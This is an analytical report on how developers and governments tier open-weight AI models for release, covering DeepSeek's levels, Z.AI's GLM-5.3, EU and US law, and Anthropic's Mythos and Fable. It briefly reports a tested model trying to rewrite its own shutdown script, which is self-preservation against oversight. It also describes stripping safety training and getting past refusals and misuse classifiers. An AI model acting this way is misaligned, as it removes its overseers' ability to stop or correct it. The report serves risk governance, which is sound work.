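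For a model near a red line, the July framework relies on identity checks, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of where people use the model. All of these need a developer who runs the service. Someone who downloads the weights avoids them, so Tse and colleagues set the margin of safety for open weights separately, using four dimensions:

- Deployment environment is where people run the model, under what rules and with what oversight. The provider of a guarded model can keep these fairly constant. A hospital and a hobbyist can each run an altered copy of an open-weight model, and its developer sees neither.
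- Threat source is who or what could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on published tricks for getting past refusals; skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine; professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build agents around it; and actors with resources like the developer's own. Accidents and a model's own misbehaviour also count.
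- Enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards. The abilities that matter most are bottlenecks, meaning those an attack can't succeed without.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand an attack and recover from it. Screening DNA orders raises it, and so does better network security.

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what the society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that screens DNA orders and unacceptable in one that doesn't. But downloads cross borders, so a developer would have to consider the least protected countries as well as its own.

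Tse and colleagues want evaluators to make one overall judgement instead of testing each dimension separately, and they give no weights for the dimensions. American drug officials weigh their eight factors the same way. This approach lets evaluators respond to unusual cases, but two careful evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about a model and have trouble finding where they disagreed.

### Why the threshold is lower for open weights

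Tse and colleagues set a lower threshold for open-weight models than for guarded ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a provider's filters and monitoring stop enough misuse to keep the danger from a guarded model tolerable until it scores 70 on a test of hacking skill. If the provider publishes the weights of a model that scores 60, those filters are gone and all four groups of users can reach it at once. The open model may then be as dangerous as the guarded one at 70, so the threshold for open weights should be about 60.

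The size of that allowance depends on whether evaluators score the model as released or by its extractable capability. If the model that scored 60 as released scores 68 after fine-tuning, the higher score already accounts for most of the ten-point gap. Judging the 68 against a threshold of 60 would count the removable safeguards twice. Some allowance would still make sense, because a capability test doesn't measure how many people will use the model or where.

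Openness can also raise the threshold, because defenders can run the model on their own machines and adapt it, and outsiders can find flaws that the developer missed. Tse and colleagues accept that thresholds might rise over time for this reason, if defences improve faster than both the models and attackers' access to them. That seems more likely in cybersecurity, where the same model can find a flaw and help repair it, than in biology, where a new pathogen design may take hours to produce and a vaccine takes months.

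### Green, yellow and red zones

The judgement places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even from maliciously altered copies | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further measures | Releases in stages, admits only vetted users, or offers a service while it evaluates the weights |
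| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones release until a new evaluation |

The green zone is hard to reach because the developer has to consider altered copies as well as the original model. Safety training won't help much if users can remove it. The most durable measure Tse and colleagues found is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it.

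A developer can move a model from yellow to red before release, but once the weights are public, moving it to the red zone has little practical effect. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to retest a model after any material change to its training, the tools it can use or the way they release it.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and made all the improvements in later training, during which hacking ability grew faster than it had expected. A rule that required new tests only for new base models would not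 have required them for GLM-5.3.

According to Z.AI's figures, cited in *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the new model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting them, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The new model was slightly ahead of two leading guarded models, Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6), at finding flaws, but behind both at exploiting them.

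Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, after trials with vetted security partners and a wider hosted service. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's continuing requirement that organisations register to use their strongest hacking models.

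The delay probably helped defenders a little. Partners could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had the model, and Z.AI launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for weaknesses, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). But two weeks is a short time to find a flaw, write a patch and get thousands of organisations to install it. Work on refusals during those weeks had less lasting value, because Fasano and colleagues later got past the safeguards with simple techniques.

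Z.AI's licence also requires any firm with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before it offers GLM-5.3 to others as a service, as IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This covers the big cloud companies, which could offer the model to millions of people, but not smaller hosts or anyone who runs it privately. Private use takes substantial hardware, with a minimum of 217 gigabytes according to Cornelißen, and that probably keeps out more casual attackers than the licence does.

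Until 28 August, Z.AI treated GLM-5.3 as the framework would treat a yellow model. Under the framework, publishing the full weights implies that the remaining risk was broadly acceptable, even from altered copies. That is a bold judgement about a model that had more than doubled its predecessor's score for exploiting flaws. Z.AI made that judgement about three months before the framework appeared, and three of its employees contributed to the framework. The example therefore shows how Z.AI explains its decision, but it isn't evidence that the framework would have stopped a release the company wanted to make.

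### DeepSeek's separate approvals

DeepSeek offers its models through a website and an API, and also publishes weights, mostly under a licence with few restrictions. Its policy requires separate approval for the hosted service and the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If a model passes only the first review, customers can use it through DeepSeek, but people who need to run a model on their own machines must use an earlier or less risky one.

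The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, lists the behaviours this covers, including self-replication, deception, seeking power and building other AI systems. DeepSeek tests for loss of control in both channels, although Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

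For each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If a model can deceive people, DeepSeek treats it differently depending on whether it tends to do so, as 刘 explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). This distinction is more useful for a hosted model, because someone who downloads a model's weights can train the tendency into it.

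DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish without its hosted service's safeguards, because they aren't included with the weights. Removing them can change the results a lot. In Concordia AI's tests of one DeepSeek model, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the service's filters and 12% with them. DeepSeek's test removes the filters but leaves the model's refusal training in place, so it measures what an ordinary user gets on the day of release. To measure extractable capability, DeepSeek would also have to fine-tune the model as an attacker might.

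### Levels L1 to L3

DeepSeek then compares the model with two references. One is the strongest open-weight model that people can download at the time. The other is the frontier, which it represents with leading closed models available through an API. The comparison gives one of three levels:

| Level | Position in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
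| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek must record internally |

A red-line analysis assesses how close the remaining risk comes to an unacceptable outcome. DeepSeek draws its red-line categories from the same July framework that Tse and colleagues used. At L2, it prefers safeguards that keep working after release. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable at any level, it won't go ahead, and it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

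DeepSeek assigns a level in each risk area and ignores overall rankings, since a model that is mediocre on average may still lead the world in one dangerous skill. Reaching L3 in any one area triggers the strictest condition. In Toh and Jain's scheme, the worst result also determines the tier. This rule suits published weights because a developer can't release a model's chemistry skills while withholding its hacking skills.

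Within one area, the choice of test can still decide the level. With Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the frontier, GLM-5.3 would be L3 for finding flaws, because it scores 0.7 points higher than the better of those two models. For exploiting flaws, it would be L2 at most. An evaluator who averaged the two abilities might get either result. A 0.7-point difference could easily come from chance or from how the testers set up the model, yet it could decide whether the developer has to establish a safety margin.

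### How relative tiers drift

The levels change with the references. Suppose, again with invented scores, that the strongest open-weight model scores 60 for cyberattacks and the frontier is at 80.

| Event | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | Model under review | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer reviews a new model | 60 | 80 | 65 | L2 |
| It publishes that model, and a rival model comes up for review | 65 | 80 | 64 | L1 |
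| A much stronger model comes up for review | 65 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Another company launches a better guarded model | 65 | 90 | 82 | L2 |

Before the first release, the rival model at 64 would have been L2 and needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but afterwards it needs neither. The model at 82 drops from L3 to L2 but is no safer, because its weights and abilities have not changed.

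The first shift is easier to defend. Anyone who wants to misuse a model can already download the one that scores 65, so another at 64 adds little risk. But if the first model needs a rack of expensive chips and the second runs on a laptop, many more people can use the second. DeepSeek's levels compare capability, so they don't reflect this difference in accessibility.

The second shift doesn't follow from marginal risk. Publishing the model at 82 would raise the best downloadable score from 65 to 82 whether the frontier is at 80 or 90, because attackers can't download the new guarded model. The guarded model could make the release safer if defenders have used it to repair the flaws that a model at 82 would find, but that takes time and depends on who had access. In biology, a stronger guarded model may do little to protect the public against a weaker open one.

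Other developers can also raise the threshold for DeepSeek's extra checks. If a company with no safety policy published a model at 79, DeepSeek could classify its own model at 78 as L1 and the extra checks wouldn't apply.

### The case for comparing models with each other

Relative tiers have advantages because hacking skill, unlike the strength of a peroxide solution, has no natural unit, and tests of it become less informative as models approach the maximum score. A rule that set the limit at 70 on a particular test would need rewriting whenever evaluators replaced the test, but a comparison with the best current models can use whichever test is most informative.

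Holding back a model that is weaker than one already on the internet also deprives users of its benefits and protects almost nobody. DeepSeek wants to keep those benefits, which in its view include faster research, outside scrutiny and letting defenders run models locally. Strict fixed limits could prevent it from publishing a model that would make no practical difference to an attacker.

The lower American drug schedules are also defined by comparison with other drugs, but drugs don't become more potent every few months, so those comparisons stay fairly stable. The reference models used to define AI tiers change much faster.

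Tse and colleagues use comparison with closed models more narrowly, to decide how thoroughly to test a model. A model beyond the frontier of closed models should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one at the frontier should get standardised tests, and one well below it needs only lighter checks. The decision to release still depends on the red lines. This is a better use of a moving reference point, because misjudging a model's position affects how much testing it gets but doesn't directly change how much danger is acceptable.

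Their own threshold can also move, because it depends partly on societal resilience. But a society that patches its software faster can absorb more risk, whereas a higher score for another developer's guarded model may change nothing.

### DeepSeek's safeguards against drift

Red-line analysis is DeepSeek's main protection against drift. The model at 82 in the example still needs one after it falls to L2. If the analysts judge the outcome and ignore the label, they should reach the same conclusion as before, because the possible harm is the same. DeepSeek also can't raise the open-weight reference with its own releases without a red-line analysis, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than the current leader, and L2 and L3 models both need the analysis.

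The protection fails at L1. If another company published a model at 83, DeepSeek's model at 82 would fall to L1 and no longer need a red-line analysis, even if nobody had analysed the other company's model. DeepSeek would still run its standard assessment and the test without service safeguards, which might reveal the danger. A safer rule would require a red-line analysis for any model more capable than those DeepSeek has already analysed, whatever other companies have published.

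According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek also records severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, marginal contribution, and cumulative contribution when it estimates a risk. Cumulative contribution addresses Bengio and colleagues' concern about small increases that add up. For example, if successive releases raise the best open-weight score from 60 to 65, 70, 75 and then 79, no step is larger than 5 points, but the total increase is 19.

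Recording that total helps only if someone is prepared to act on it, and DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek could make the record more useful by comparing every new model with both the current reference and a frozen one, such as the strongest open-weight model of January 2026. The committee would then see the 19-point total as well as the latest increase of 4 or 5 points.

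### Who decides

The developer makes the final decision under both schemes. At DeepSeek, an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the weights of any L2 or L3 model. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, its members come from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts are invited when necessary. The teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases. This separation is useful, but the committee includes people whose departments may want the model released quickly.

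Each model card must confirm that DeepSeek carried out the evaluation, summarise the results and explain the decision to release. But DeepSeek hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, so readers may learn that a margin exists without learning how wide it is. 程 considers measuring that margin one of the policy's unsolved problems.

Concordia AI is the closest thing DeepSeek and Z.AI have to a shared outside examiner. It co-wrote the red lines that both companies use, wrote the November framework with Z.AI, and evaluated a DeepSeek model at the company's request. It cannot block a release by either company.

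Both schemes are voluntary. Tse and colleagues offer recommendations to developers, and DeepSeek can rewrite its own policy. China's national cybersecurity standards committee has called on model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, but neither scheme gives a regulator the power to enforce a tier. 刘 doubts that companies in such a competitive market will keep their safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek will face that conflict the first time one of its models reaches L3 while a competitor is about to publish a similar one.

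## Laws that treat open and closed weights differently

Z.AI and DeepSeek can change their release rules at any time. Governments can make such rules binding, but so far they have mostly regulated open-weight models more lightly than closed ones. The European Union exempts many open-source developers from some disclosure requirements. The United States planned to require export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but not for published weights. Chinese legal scholars want to limit which weights developers may publish, but no Chinese law does so yet.

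### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has one class for general-purpose models and another, with stricter rules, for those with "systemic risk". The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A program that can only play chess doesn't count, however much computing power its training used.

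The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* describes two ways a model can enter the stricter class. A model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with benchmarks and other technical tools. The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

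When it designates a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computing power used for training, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences;
- test results, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use;
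- its reach in the European market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

Reach and the number of end-users measure access, while the other criteria are mostly indirect signs of potency. The annex doesn't specify how much each criterion counts, so the Commission has to use its judgement. Having 10,000 business users establishes only that a model has high reach, which the Commission weighs with the other criteria before deciding whether the model belongs in the stricter class.

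Counting registered users makes sense for a closed-weight model because its provider has a list of accounts. But if 50,000 European companies download an open-weight model and run it on their own servers, none has to register with the developer. The official count could be close to zero, even though the model reaches far more companies than a service with 10,000 business customers.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* allows thresholds to reflect how a developer puts a model on the market and how many users it may affect. The Commission could therefore set a lower threshold for downloadable models, as Tse and colleagues recommend, but Article 51 still sets the same threshold for open and closed models.

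A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model doesn't belong in the stricter class. The Commission won't accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. This approach is close to measuring a model's potency without its safeguards.

A more promising argument for keeping an open-weight model out of the class is that other models have overtaken it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. An open-weight model six months behind the most advanced models might therefore stay out of the class, even if it could do as much harm as a model that was in the class a year earlier. The Commission could still designate the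 open-weight model because of its impact. DeepSeek's relative levels also shift as the most advanced models improve.

### What open-source developers escape

The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models cover some duties but not others:

| Duty | Closed model | Exempt open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
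| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks, and protecting the model from attack | No | No | Yes |

European legislators exempted open-source developers from some documentation requirements because they wanted to encourage research and growth, and considered that these developers already provide much of the transparency the requirements are meant to ensure. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, alter and redistribute the model without paying.

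The exemption depends on the licence as well as on publishing the weights. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get an extra permit. It can include reasonable safety terms if they are based on objective criteria and don't discriminate unfairly. Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 is a borderline case, because its security review applies only to the largest hosts. A developer could conceivably lose the exemption by adding a clause meant to make the release safer.

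The exemption also ends if the model enters the systemic-risk class, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such open-source models face the additional duties. The Act then formally treats open and closed models alike, but some of the duties achieve less for open models. For example, protecting the weights from theft is pointless once they are publicly available.

Someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, which only a large company could afford. Removing a model's safety training can cost less than $200, so the people most likely to make an open-weight model more dangerous would fall far below the threshold. The rule therefore exempts hobbyists who openly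 publish altered versions, as well as criminals, who would ignore the duties anyway.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), which left the 10²⁵ threshold in place. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

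### The American diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on exports of AI technology. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). Dual-use models have both civilian and military uses.

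BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* imposed a worldwide licensing requirement on model weights, starting at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European threshold. It also covered some weights that companies produced outside the United States. The rule did not control weights that were freely available to the public, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

As a result, a company that had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could have needed a licence to copy the weights to one secure data centre abroad, but not to post the same file on a public website. The LessWrong post *The Open Weight Paradox* takes its title from this contrast.

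BIS justified the new control on national security and foreign policy grounds. It excluded open weights partly because American export law generally doesn't cover published information. It also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being, and that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. That view was reasonable in January 2025, but it depends on the capability gap, which Hedlin describes as narrowing.

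The Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). By August 2026 no replacement had appeared, and the United States had no legal tool for controlling published weights (Cheung and Wang 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

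On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The next day, Z.AI published GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, Lawfare reported. The restriction has since ended, but while it lasted, anyone looking for an alternative could download a model that no provider supervised.

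### The 2026 review of frontier models

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain AI models in the 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On 4 August, officials told the leading AI companies that the government would ask them to submit only closed American models that showed state-of-the-art hacking ability on benchmarks. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that open-weight models from American companies such as Nvidia would be exempt.

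These details come from unnamed people who knew about the plan. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Ramkumar's sources expected the plan to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX, and thought companies might disagree with the White House about what counts as state of the art. Submission is voluntary, though executives consider refusing risky. Xinhua adds that an exempt open-weight model might face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

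The exemption makes little difference at present, because the most capable open-weight models are Chinese and the review covers only American ones. An American open-weight model that isn't state of the art would not be reviewed even without the exemption. The exemption would start to matter once an American company was about to publish weights with state-of-the-art hacking ability. A review would be most useful then, because nobody can withdraw the weights after they are published.

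### Chinese proposals for tiers and a negative list

The Chinese government has let companies publish some of their best models, and Cheung and Wang describe how it benefits. China has much less computing power than the United States, and improvements to published models by developers around the world make up for some of the shortage. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to models whose weights are public. Government departments, banks and the army can run these models offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off.

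Several Chinese scholars nevertheless want limits. In May 2026, at a roundtable convened by a court within the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

1. Developers could open-source basic and general-purpose technology after filing it with a regulator.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
3. Developers would not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only within a strictly controlled scope.

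Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a negative list of models whose weights developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone find flaws in computer systems or work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons.

Under both proposals, a model's class determines how widely its developer may share it. Chen's classes depend on a technology's importance to the country rather than the harm it could do. An unusually efficient model with no dangerous skills might count as strategic because foreign rivals would copy it. Huang's list is closer to a hazard scale with a red line, but it needs a capability threshold. Almost any good coding model can find some security flaws, so the list, read literally, would have stopped the release of GLM-5.3 and many weaker models.

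Neither proposal is law. Cheung and Wang report that officials from China's Commerce Ministry have met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Uren (2026) writes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. DeepSeek's voluntary policy has more detailed release tiers than Chen's proposal.

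Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, expects Chinese officials to restrict open releases only if security risks that they can't reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt restrictions, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. A serious cyberattack, or proof that a model had helped someone develop a pathogen, seems more likely to do so. Even then, officials might require developers to filter dangerous material out of training data rather than ban open releases.

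Webster also suggests that Chinese officials expect American companies, which are ahead, to run into new dangers first. Beijing would then have time to stop the next Chinese release, but it could not undo earlier ones.

### Why publication brings lighter rules

Licensing a closed-weight model while leaving an equally capable downloadable one unregulated seems backwards on a scale of potency and accessibility. One explanation is that controls on public information are hard to enforce. According to an article in Just Security, export controls on open-source models would be porous, and it would be better to match each model's form of release to its risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar concession for chemicals that industry produces in bulk.

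This argument is strong for weights that are already public but much weaker for weights a developer is about to publish. Before the first upload, one company holds the files, and a government can regulate that company as easily as a closed developer. American officials could require tests before Nvidia or Meta publishes a model, although they couldn't require the same of Z.AI in China.

American law may also protect publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that nobody yet knows whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, and wants any licensing system to include protections for speech in either case. Requiring a licence to publish weights is more open to a First Amendment objection than requiring one to send a secret file to a foreign data centre.

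Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, Lawfare reported in September. Some signatories have a financial interest, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run these models. But many users would also lose out if developers stopped publishing model weights, whereas requiring a licence to export closed weights mainly burdens the company that owns them.

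Export controls also have a different aim from a hazard scale. Officials use them partly to keep a country's best technology from its rivals. For that purpose, wide access to a model is a reason not to control it, because rivals can already get it.

### A safe harbour for tested weights

Leading AI companies want to cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models without breaking antitrust law. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour, which would legally protect them from antitrust liability for this cooperation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

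The best argument for this bargain is that people will use open weights anyway. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to hijack or jailbreak. A hospital that has to keep patients' records on its own machines would be better off with a model that independent evaluators had examined. The bargain also makes release conditional on a test of danger, whereas the European exemption for ordinary open-source models depends mainly on the licence and what the developer publishes.

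However, a safer American model wouldn't remove the others from the internet. An attacker would choose whichever model was most useful, so the benefit would go mainly to honest users. The evaluators would also have to measure each model's extractable capability and be free to delay a scheduled release if the results were bad. The bargain looks safest for models that add little to what people can already download.

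### Controls on hosting

The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, as Webster notes, so many people use them through a hosting company. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosting is a plausible chokepoint because a host can check who its customers are, filter their requests and refuse to run versions without safeguards.

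In 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking, but the rule never took effect. In September 2026, Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

Liability based on a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for a hazard tier. It would discourage companies from hosting a harmless Chinese model but would not cover a dangerous American one. A better rule would apply to every model above a set level of extractable capability and exempt hosts that had checked their customers and acted on signs of abuse.

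Strict hosting rules might send customers to hosts in other countries. Like any check on rented machines, they would also miss people who run models on their own hardware.

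## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable under different access

A company that hosts a model can set different limits for different users, as Anthropic has done since June 2026 with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, which are the same underlying model. Vetted security and biology teams can apply for Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, but a weaker model answers some requests. Without safeguards the two are equally potent, so only a difference in access can put them in different tiers. American law similarly schedules cannabis according to whether it came from a licensed supplier.

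### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of this class, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company still needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new ones on a less capable model first.

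Anthropic used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of the thousands of flaws without human guidance.

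Project Glasswing gave organisations that could repair such flaws access to Mythos Preview, but not to its weights. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and they were joined by more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners could scan their own code and the open-source code they relied on. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

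The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). But a company also gains publicity by calling its product too dangerous to sell, so outside evidence about the model's potency matters.

### Evidence on potency

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

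Anthropic put more weight on finding flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners found more than 10,000 serious ones, but it gives no comparison with a weaker model. The partners were searching unusually hard, with free credits, and a weaker model might have found many of the same flaws. CyberScoop reported that a security product using Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model already on public sale, had been used to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Epoch AI's caution therefore seems right about finding flaws. The ability to exploit flaws matters more for a hazard tier, because an attacker needs a working attack, while a defender can often repair a flaw without one.

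In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability, which suggests how long such a lead lasts. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, but AISI's leaves less time for repairs before anyone can download a similar model.

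Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies. The model had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Anthropic also describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is a warning sign but is far from showing that the model could help someone make a weapon.

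Anthropic's formal risk categories don't explain its access decisions very well. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1, the September version, as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released, but places it in the lower category of cyber risk under one of its frameworks. In biology, the model fell short of the next tier under another framework. Anthropic restricted it in both areas anyway. The categories are evidently too broad to determine who gets access, so the company must be relying on finer judgements that it hasn't formalised as tiers.

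### How Fable reached the public

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no AI developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. Anthropic had been working on them for months, but outsiders had one week between the two statements.

In their system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one model. According to SC Media, classifiers (separate AI systems that look for misuse) check each exchange in Fable in two stages. A quick check of the model's internal activity flags suspicious traffic, and a classifier then makes the final decision. If it detects a cybersecurity, biology or chemistry request that its rules cover, or an apparent attempt to collect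 answers to train a rival model, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice.

The protection therefore depends on what Opus 4.8 can do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. CyberScoop was less reassuring, calling the model's cybersecurity abilities impressive, though not unique and generally much weaker than those of Mythos Preview. A Fable user gets about as much help with hacking as an Opus user if the classifiers work, but has access to Mythos's abilities if they fail.

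Anthropic has since released two more pairs:

| Month in 2026 | Restricted model | Public model | Price per million tokens, in and out |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | None | $25 and $125 |
| June | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | $10 and $50 |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | $10 and $50, with cheaper reuse of stored text |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 |

The price per token, a short piece of text, has fallen by about two-thirds since April, which makes the models more accessible even to people whose permissions haven't changed. Fable 5.1 also began to help users find security flaws, though not to write exploits for them. This limit fits Epoch AI's evidence, in which Mythos Preview clearly stood out at exploitation.

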